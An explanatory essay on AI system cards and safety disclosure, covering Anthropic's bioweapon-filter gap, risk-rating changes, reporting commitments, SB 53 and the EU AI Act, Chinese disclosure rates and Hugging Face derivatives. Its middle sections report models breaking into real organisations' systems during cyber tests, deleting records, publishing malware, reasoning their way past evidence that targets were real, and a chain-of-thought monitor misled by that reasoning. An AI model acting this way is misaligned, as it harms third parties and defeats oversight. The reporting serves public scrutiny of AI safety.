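A filter can screen only the traffic that passes through it. Anthropic runs filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors chat with its models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging.

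After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the human messages for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from deliberate attempts to find weaknesses. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk.

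That is good evidence that little harm occurred, but it doesn't show that the safeguards were sound. Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors that supplied the contractors. It also said the discovery made it more likely that other unknown gaps existed. Its February risk report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low".

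A small gap in a good filter's coverage can let through more harmful requests than the filter's own errors do. Suppose a filter stops 99% of the harmful requests it checks, but 2% of all harmful requests come through a service where it is off. About 3% then get through in total, three times the filter's 1% error rate. An attacker who knows about the gap can send every request through that service. A card therefore needs to include where a safeguard runs as well as how often it works.

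Access controls can fail separately. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the route had been open for several weeks.

### Whether the standard for "low" was fixed beforehand

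A developer can always call the remaining risk low if it decides what "low" means after seeing the results. A label can also stay the same while the developer's estimate of the risk rises, as happened at Anthropic. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) judged the risk from the company's models to be "very low, but not fully negligible". In June 2026, Anthropic also rated the risk from Sonnet 5 "very low", but said it was higher than for previous Sonnet models. In July, it rated the risk from Opus 5 "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview".

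On August 14, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", and it kept that rating in the Opus 5.5 card in September. The Next Web reports that Anthropic attributed the increase to recent disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. But Anthropic said that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", and that it had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. Mowshowitz thought the extra caution was right.

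The different labels in the July and September cards do not show that Opus 5.5 was more dangerous than Opus 5. Anthropic had become less certain about its models in general before it released Opus 5.5, and a reader who compared only those two cards could easily miss this.

Anthropic also gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to review the draft report. The review said that the decision to raise the rating had been "genuinely contested inside the company". It called one section more reassuring than the full record supported and criticized Anthropic for completely redacting an informative incident. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. The disclosures are useful, but a review by one of the models under assessment does not replace an external review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the report but had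 not done so.

A capability threshold should leave less room for judgment than a word like "low". But developers don't always say that a model is definitely above or below the threshold, so the exact wording of their claim matters.

| Wording | What the developer is claiming | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not reached | The evidence places the model below the threshold | Anthropic on Opus 5.5 and CB-2 |
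| Cannot rule out | The model may have reached the threshold | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra and "Critical" cyber capability, August 2026 |
| Treated as reached, as a precaution | The evidence is not conclusive, but the developer applies the safeguards anyway | OpenAI on GPT-5.3-Codex and "High" cyber capability, February 2026 |
| Reached | The developer has decided that the model meets the threshold | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra and "Critical" cyber capability, September 2026 |

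Treating a threshold as reached is sensible when a mistake could be catastrophic and better evidence would take months to collect. It lets a developer add safeguards before anyone has proved the danger. But readers can't tell from the phrase "cannot rule out" whether the model is just below the threshold or far above it. Testers may also be unable to rule something out only because their tests are poor. It therefore helps to know what the developer did in response. In Astra's case, Axios reported that OpenAI slowed the release.

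Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, require different evidence. A trial with beginners is relevant to CB-1 but not to CB-2, which depends on whether a model can replace rare experts.

Anthropic has also rewritten the threshold for novel weapons. The Next Web reports that it used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. On its face, that suggests the models might have met the old threshold.

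The case for the new wording is that "significantly help" could describe a good textbook, and a company should be able to correct a threshold that would impose heavy restrictions for little benefit. Mowshowitz accepts that developers sometimes need to loosen their rules and that replacing experts is a reasonable main scenario. But he worries about ignoring other ways a model could help, and wants a much higher bar for changing a rule when a model is about to trigger it. Without that bar, the threshold can't serve its purpose of committing the developer before it knows how burdensome the commitment will be.

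Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's safety framework mostly obliges Anthropic to make a good argument for releasing a model. "They decide what is a good argument," he writes. An outside reviewer could help, but only if Anthropic had to respond when the reviewer found the argument unconvincing.

### The cards and the 2026 incidents

In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Kumari, who does not name the models, reports that they had become focused on solving the test and tried to reach its solutions. OpenAI later found that a model had probed the limits of its environment during an earlier training run that contributed to the model involved in the incident. This fits Apollo Research's argument that tests of a final checkpoint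 could not have caught the problem.

Anthropic has named most of the models in its own incidents. It disclosed three incidents on July 30 and later found a fourth. All four occurred in exercises from the same outside partner, in which a model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did, because of what Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes as a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner. The table draws on Anthropic's later assessment of the models' alignment in these incidents.

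| Model | What happened | What Anthropic concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early checkpoint | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | No more severe than the others on a preliminary review |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records | Knew the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 systems installed, then gained access to a security company's database | Acted recklessly despite strong evidence that the systems were real |
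| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated third-party accounts | Misread the evidence at first, but stopped once it realized the systems were real |

Anthropic had described milder versions of this conduct before. Its February report on Opus 4.6 mentioned risky actions taken without permission, including sending emails, and still rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible", according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials. Fable 5, which is the same model as Mythos 5 with different safeguards according to their card, had justified fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. A careful reader would have known that these models sometimes overstepped, but would have had little reason to expect one to delete a real company's records.

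The "very low" rating in the Opus 5 card now also looks less well supported. Anthropic based it partly on its conclusion about Fable 5, and six days after publishing the card, it disclosed what that same model had done as Mythos 5.

The breaches were in Anthropic's records long before anyone there noticed them. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January, before Anthropic published the model's card. By March 6, Anthropic had corrected the card several times, including after better software found more cases of cheating on benchmarks. The company did not find the January breach until August.

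A letter from US Rep. Casar's office points out that Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter says that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Mowshowitz raises the same point against Anthropic's claim that it would notice if its models seriously misbehaved. Anthropic has since scanned about 481 million transcripts and says it found no other cases as severe or worse.

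Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later decided it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task.

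Mythos 5 claimed to be in a test and behaved worse, with real victims. This complicates developers' usual worry about evaluation awareness, which is that a model will recognize a test and behave better than it would in use.

Anthropic's earlier alignment tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. None had used a cyber exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted systems. Anthropic has since added one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the lower rates mean for real systems. The weakened-sandbox test in the Opus 5.5 card checks for a similar fault.

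The incidents are also evidence of how far Anthropic can rely on monitoring. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch this behavior, and that the cyber filters on Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Those filters were off, as is standard in tests of this kind. A separate monitor, which reads a model's chain of thought afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Such a monitor is a weak second safeguard because reasoning that misleads the model can also mislead the monitor.

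The breaches don't prove that the "very low" ratings were wrong, because the ratings concerned catastrophes and the breaches were much smaller. Anthropic says the models never tried to hide what they had done, pursued no goals beyond their assigned tasks and are unlikely to act this way in ordinary use. It also believes the four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. But the lack of isolation doesn't explain everything Mythos 5 did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave the model access to the live internet, and the model took unauthorized actions there.

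## When a card is due, and what happens when it is late, short or missing

Anthropic published its "very low" rating for Claude Opus 5 with the model, so critics could challenge it. In 2025, people sometimes used a new model for weeks before its developer published a card, and OpenAI released one model without a system card. The companies had promised governments that they would report on their models, but the promises were unclear about when a report was due and which models needed one.

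### The promises of 2023 and 2024

On July 21, 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the text of the commitments, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), the companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should cover safety evaluations, limitations that affect where people should use the model, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies may withhold results on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

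The commitments don't define "release", and a developer may offer a model as a "preview", or only to its highest-paying subscribers, months before calling it generally available. They set no deadline either, although a report on whether a model is fit for deployment is most useful before deployment. They also don't define "significant", so a developer can decide whether an update to an existing model counts.

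The scope clause is the most open to interpretation. It limits the promise to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, nearly every major model since then is in scope. If it means the time of each release, a developer owes a report only when its new model is more powerful than everything already on the market. Suppose one company releases the most powerful model yet in January and a competitor releases a slightly weaker one in March. Under the second reading, the competitor owes no report, even if its model could help someone build a weapon.

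In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, according to the UK government. The signatories included xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. The text, reprinted in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also commits them to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". It sets no deadline for a report on an individual model.

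The Seoul text defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This definition covers a model that equals the best but may not cover one slightly below it. Companies must be open about how they carry out the commitments, unless publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The companies themselves decide whether this exception applies. They must also explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing risks. A company could comply by stating that no outsider had been involved, but not by refusing to answer.

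Neither set of commitments has penalties. In the White House text, the companies intended their promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The text doesn't specify whether a state law would be enough, so a company could now argue that California's law has replaced its 2023 promise.

### Four releases in 2025

| Model | First available | First safety document | Delay |
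|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | February 2 | System card, February 25 | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | Six-page model card, April 16 | 22 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14 | No system card | Not applicable |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9 | Model card, August 20 | 42 days |

Google advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Those claims made it hard to argue that the White House commitments did not cover the model, even if the frontier moves. Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the commitments almost certainly applied to it. Google DeepMind told them on April 2 that it had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". It did not answer their questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested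 the model.

The short card appeared two weeks later, and Google published a longer report in late June. In August, 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, reports that they also objected to the first card's lack of detail on outside evaluations. The lawmakers asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable and to name outside testers and the dates of their tests.

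Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It also said that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had examined Gemini 2.5, answering the question it had avoided in April.

The White House commitments cover "public releases", and the March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro was surely one, because the public could use it. People who used the model in March needed the information as much as people who started in June. Google could argue that its longer report was roughly on time, since it called the March version a preview and didn't declare the model generally available until mid-June. The lawmakers also cited the Seoul commitments, but their case there is weaker because those commitments set no date for reporting on a model. However, Google went months without answering a question about outside testing that it had promised to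 address.

OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and needed no separate safety report, because the company's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini outperformed it on many benchmarks. That is a fair reading of the Seoul definition. It also fits the White House commitments if the frontier advances as better models are released, but not if it stays fixed at GPT-4, which GPT-4.1 surpassed.

If OpenAI's reading is right, any company with one very strong model can release any number of weaker models without reporting on them. But weaker models can also have serious faults. For example, the GPT-4o update that flattered users excessively came out in the same month as GPT-4.1, and GPT-4o was not OpenAI's most capable model either. An exemption for models below the frontier makes more sense for dangerous capabilities, since tests on a stronger model give some idea of the most a weaker one could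 do. Even then, the developer needs to identify the stronger model and explain why its results apply to the weaker one.

Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, raised the question of what counts as a new model. OpenAI built it on a version of o3, which it had not yet released. At first, OpenAI offered Deep Research only to subscribers to the most expensive ChatGPT plan, and it published the system card when it extended access to cheaper plans. Paying customers were therefore using an unreleased model through Deep Research before OpenAI had published a card for either.

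xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, but it took six weeks to publish a card for Grok 4. Researchers at competing companies criticized the delay in public. A late card is also less useful than it would have been on the day of release, because customers have already built products on the model. At the pace of 2026, a delay of three weeks could last until the developer's next major release, as it would have between Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

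A developer may have run the tests even if it hasn't published a card, and Google said it had. But when a developer publishes late, everyone else has to trust its decision during the weeks when outside criticism could do the most good.

### What the companies published afterwards

OpenAI later put some safety results for GPT-4.1 on a web page that it updates as it tests more models. In 2026 it published system cards for GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Google DeepMind published a fuller account of Gemini 3, though its Gemini 3.6 Flash card relies partly on links to older cards. xAI documented safety tests of Grok 4.1. Meta, whose brief card for Llama 4 also drew criticism, has since added detail to its safety framework about how it identifies risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

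The main dispute about large American developers is now whether a card contains what it should, rather than whether it exists. For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies' broader openness on 100 indicators. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The researchers found companies least open about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and what effects that use has.

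The fall in the average overstates the change in companies' behavior. The researchers added companies they had not scored before, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They also replaced many indicators with more demanding ones, so a company could publish the same information as a year earlier and still lose points.

The xAI score is harder to explain away, especially since the *AI Transparency Atlas*, by Mamirov and colleagues, gave the same company roughly 80%. Both results date from late 2025. The Atlas gives more weight to safety testing, while the Index covers in much more detail how a company built its model and what happens after release. A company can document refusals and attacks at length and still disclose little about what is in its training data.

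### The count of Chinese releases

SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and September 15, 2026, by the Chinese developers Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. It found a published safety result that it could match to a specific model for 31 of them (3.6%). Only nine (1.1%) had one by the day of launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, which carries a Reuters report. The remaining 13 presumably had some safety disclosure, but no result that could be matched to the specific model.

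Under this definition, a result counted if it gave a number or a substantive finding on a topic such as harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that the developer had trained a model to be safe, or had evaluated it, did not count. For example, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), DeepSeek states in its public account of its methods that it conducts safety evaluations and simulated attacks. That describes the company's policy, but readers can't use it to judge any particular model.

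The counting method lowers the percentage. SemiAnalysis included 116 research models along with 741 models meant for products, and it did not apply a result for one model to other sizes in the same family. If a developer releases a model in eight sizes and publishes a thorough test of only the largest, the count records one release with a result and seven without. This is defensible, because smaller versions can behave differently, but it puts companies that release many sizes at a disadvantage. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies by safety, because companies name and divide their releases differently.

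SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. Google, Meta and Microsoft have also released hundreds of small and experimental models since 2021, and their percentage might be low too if all of these were counted. It would therefore be a mistake to compare 3.6% with the nearly complete record of cards for recent OpenAI and Anthropic flagships.

The firm also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. OpenAI and Anthropic publish results on at least the first two for their strongest models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, calls Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers.

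Developers may have run tests they never published, and others have tested their models too. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated research body, evaluated 15 models from three companies in July 2025. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT's tests have found high risks but that CAICT mostly publishes the results without naming the models. Researchers can learn from those results how common a weakness is, but a customer can't tell whether a particular model has it.

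Chinese law gives developers little reason to publish more. SemiAnalysis found that the binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users. China's latest AI safety governance framework, from September 2026, warns that models may deceive evaluators or conceal their abilities, but imposes no duties based on what a model can do.

### What the law requires of the original developer

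California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act is closely modeled on it and takes effect a year later. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and its Code of Practice sets out one way to comply.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
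|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations; most duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Broadly the same large developers | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; more duties for models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| What the public gets | A safety framework, and a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model | A safety framework and transparency reports | A summary of training content; under the Code, summaries of the safety framework and model report where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
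| What goes to regulators | Reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days; summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Incident reports within 72 hours | Technical documentation on request; the safety framework, full model report and serious incidents for systemic-risk models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

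SB 53 requires a developer to publish the transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. A system card or model card counts if it contains the required information. Every covered developer must state the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, describes catastrophic risk as the risk of an incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

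These rules would settle most of the arguments about the 2025 releases. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer could not delay the report by calling the product a preview or limiting it to paying subscribers. If Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 used enough computing power to be covered, their cards would have been late from the day of release.

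The law also defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, not by comparison with other models, so OpenAI could no longer leave out a card for a model like GPT-4.1 just because it had a better one. The total includes later training. If a developer uses 0.9 × 10^26 operations for a model's initial training and another 0.2 × 10^26 to improve its reasoning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 puts the model over the threshold.

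But developers rarely publish these totals, so outsiders often can't tell whether a model is covered. A more efficient developer might build an equally dangerous model with less computing power and owe no report. People will also argue over "substantially modified", as with "significant", because developers change their models all the time.

SB 53 lets a developer redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This is stricter than the Seoul exception because readers can at least see where something is missing. Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests.

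The European rules give regulators more information than the public gets. A provider of a systemic-risk model that follows the Code sends the European Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and the measures taken against them. It publishes only a summary, and only as far as this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. It can also remove passages that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Meta declined to sign the Code and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but the AI Act applies to both. Companies that modify someone else's model have separate duties, which depend on how much they change it.

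A company with worldwide revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million in Europe, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, so it has had little time to do so.

A duty that begins with deployment does not cover models that a company only uses internally. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* (2026) reports that the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 included an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. No card would have been due for that prototype. SB 53 addresses internal use through frameworks and confidential reports to the state. In August, OpenAI asked California to go further and require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach a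 third party's security. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* called the proposal a surprising reversal.

The state laws may not last. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that discourages states from regulating AI and seeks a uniform national policy. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said it was "absurd" for the federal government to pass no law and tell states not to pass any either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

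### Complaints under SB 53 and California's lawsuit

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and forbids misleading statements about compliance. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" in cyber capability. The group said that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI released the model without them.

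OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that its framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the model's system card. It said that indirect tests and expert judgment had shown no long-range autonomy, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the framework was not ambiguous at all.

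The dispute is partly about what the framework's wording meant and partly about whether the evidence was sufficient. If the framework already had the meaning OpenAI gave it, the company needed a good reason to think the model lacked long-range autonomy, and indirect tests may have been enough. If the framework did not have that meaning, OpenAI changed the rule in a system card on the day the rule would have applied. SB 53 allows a developer to change its framework, but requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. OpenAI has admitted that the wording is ambiguous, which makes a deliberate breach harder to prove and shows how a developer can benefit from writing vague rules for itself.

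Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, so the Midas Project could do no more than complain. His office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no outcome is publicly known.

In September, the group made a further allegation, which readers can partly check. OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework in May, under which it would assess each new model for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and assign a risk level from one to three in each category. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, citing Fortune, reports that the Midas Project found no such levels in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

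OpenAI denied breaking the law. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and said the newer framework explained how its practices met regulatory requirements. But the two frameworks don't cover the same dangers, which weakens this answer. The Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment of loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face break-in had just made prominent.

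OpenAI may have assigned the levels internally without publishing them. Even so, SB 53 requires a large developer to summarize, in its transparency report, the catastrophic-risk assessments it makes under its framework. The cards should therefore include a summary of any such assessments OpenAI made. If it made none, it has to explain why its framework didn't require them.

California sued OpenAI on November 16 on grounds broader than SB 53, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance rules, not under SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta is asking for court orders, the surrender of profits and $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law by each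 of two defendants. That law also covers practices that break other laws, so a breach of SB 53 could still become relevant.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office says the known attacks may be "the tip of the iceberg" because OpenAI has not answered the office's detailed questions.

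OpenAI says the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It cites its stronger safeguards, its technical reports and the independent reports on the break-in (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The court has not ruled on the allegations. The two incident counts may also reflect different definitions, since a company might publish only the cases it considers serious.

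Whatever the court decides, the case shows that a state can challenge a company's public statements about safety without a law about model cards. Bonta argues that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, and states have long brought such claims against sellers of ordinary products.

### Mandatory audits

SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but a developer can comply by reporting that it used none. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, included third-party audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 after objections from the technology industry, and Wiener left audits out of SB 53. He has predicted that they could return under California's next governor. Illinois, unlike California, requires audits.

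The EU Code comes close to requiring audits of the riskiest models. Signatories must generally have qualified independent evaluators test a systemic-risk model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator. These tests are narrower than an audit, which can also examine whether the company followed its own procedures.

An auditor could help resolve disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. With access to the tests and internal discussions, an auditor could judge whether OpenAI had good evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and whether staff had understood the framework the same way before the release. Readers of the system card have only OpenAI's word on both points.

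A law requiring audits could also produce little more than certificates. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, and if the law doesn't specify access, the audit may be based on documents the company selected. Few people have the skills to do the work. Voluntary outside testing already has these problems, but a legislature can require the minimum access and independence that voluntary testers have to negotiate with the developer.

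### Whether mandated disclosure informs anyone

The American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that laws requiring disclosure rarely work. Legislators like these laws because they cost the government little and seem to leave everyone free to choose. But most people don't read long disclosures, many who do can't interpret them, and lawmakers keep adding items to them.

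Few customers will read 244 pages about a model before asking it to edit a letter. A developer that could pay $1 million for an omission, but nothing for unclear writing, has good reason to add pages. A required entry on outside evaluators can be accurate and still omit that they had only a few days to do their work.

The duty to obey a published framework may discourage clear promises. Suppose one developer promises to delay any model that scores above 60% on a particular test, while another promises to "take appropriate measures in light of the results". The first can break the law much more easily than the second, so if regulators punish only breaches of clear promises, developers will learn to write vague ones. In Nolan's report, Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, described the law's demands as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest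 about it.

Defenders of disclosure can reply that ordinary customers don't need to read the documents, because a few expert readers can act for them. The Midas Project compared OpenAI's cards with the company's framework and found the risk levels missing. A journalist could report this to millions of people who would never open a system card. Mandatory publication also creates a dated record that a regulator can later compare with internal documents, and it stops a company from publishing only when the results are flattering.

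This is a better answer to the objection that nobody reads disclosures than to the one about vague promises. Expert readers can find a missing risk level only because OpenAI had committed to specific levels. California could reduce the problem of vague promises by prescribing more of the content itself, so that general assurances wouldn't be enough. For each dangerous-capability test, it could require basic details such as the sample size and human baseline, along with the result that would have changed the developer's decision.

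## How derivative models copy, shorten or drop disclosures

SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to companies that train very large models. But anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and publish the result under a new name with a new card. The new model is called a derivative, and the original is its base model. Whoever makes the derivative decides how much of the original developer's disclosure to pass on.

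### How people publish derivatives on Hugging Face

Hugging Face lists four kinds of derivative. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) reports how many of each kind people had made from Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta language model, by January 7, 2026.

| Kind | What its maker does | Made from Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | Trains the base model further and publishes the new weights | 845 |
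| Adapter | Trains a small add-on that users load together with the base model | 617 |
| Merge | Combines the weights of two or more models | 25 |
| Compressed copy, or quantization | Stores the weights less precisely so that the model needs less memory | 230 |

An adapter doesn't work without its base model, so its users at least find out which model that is. The other three kinds are usually complete models, and people can run them without seeing the original developer's card.

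People also make derivatives of derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the family trees of the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. One tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 146 derivatives over five generations. IBM's model has 18 direct "children", and only two, both fine-tunes, have children of their own. Someone who downloads a last-generation model is several cards away from the one IBM wrote.

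Readers can trace a model's ancestry through its metadata, a block of structured information at the top of the card file. One field names the base model, and Hugging Face's tags also show the kind of derivative. For example, a tag that begins "base_model:finetune:" ends with the name of the model that the uploader fine-tuned. The site relies on uploaders for this information. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) observed in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* that Hugging Face did not check a card's content or structure when someone published a model.

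Training software sometimes writes part of the card. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, found that 542 of the 639 environmental impact sections in the cards they studied matched the templates of two automated training tools, AutoNLP and AutoTrain. This is a good use of automation, because software can log the details of a training run more reliably than a person can remember them. But it has no record of the model's intended use, or of whether anyone has tested the model for harmful answers, unless somebody enters that information.

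### What hosted cards contain

Liang and colleagues surveyed 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 32,111 of them (43%) had a card, but those models accounted for about 90% of downloads. Of the cards, 74.3% had a section on training, 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had cards that covered limitations and 47% had cards that covered evaluation.

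Even a completed limitations section could be uninformative. Among those top 100 models, about 89% of these sections included a disclaimer, such as "not intended for production", which may protect the developer from blame but doesn't describe how the model fails.

The researchers also tested whether better cards attract users. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. The new cards averaged roughly 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The team added them in two batches, a week apart, and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. It also followed 92 similar models whose cards were left unchanged.

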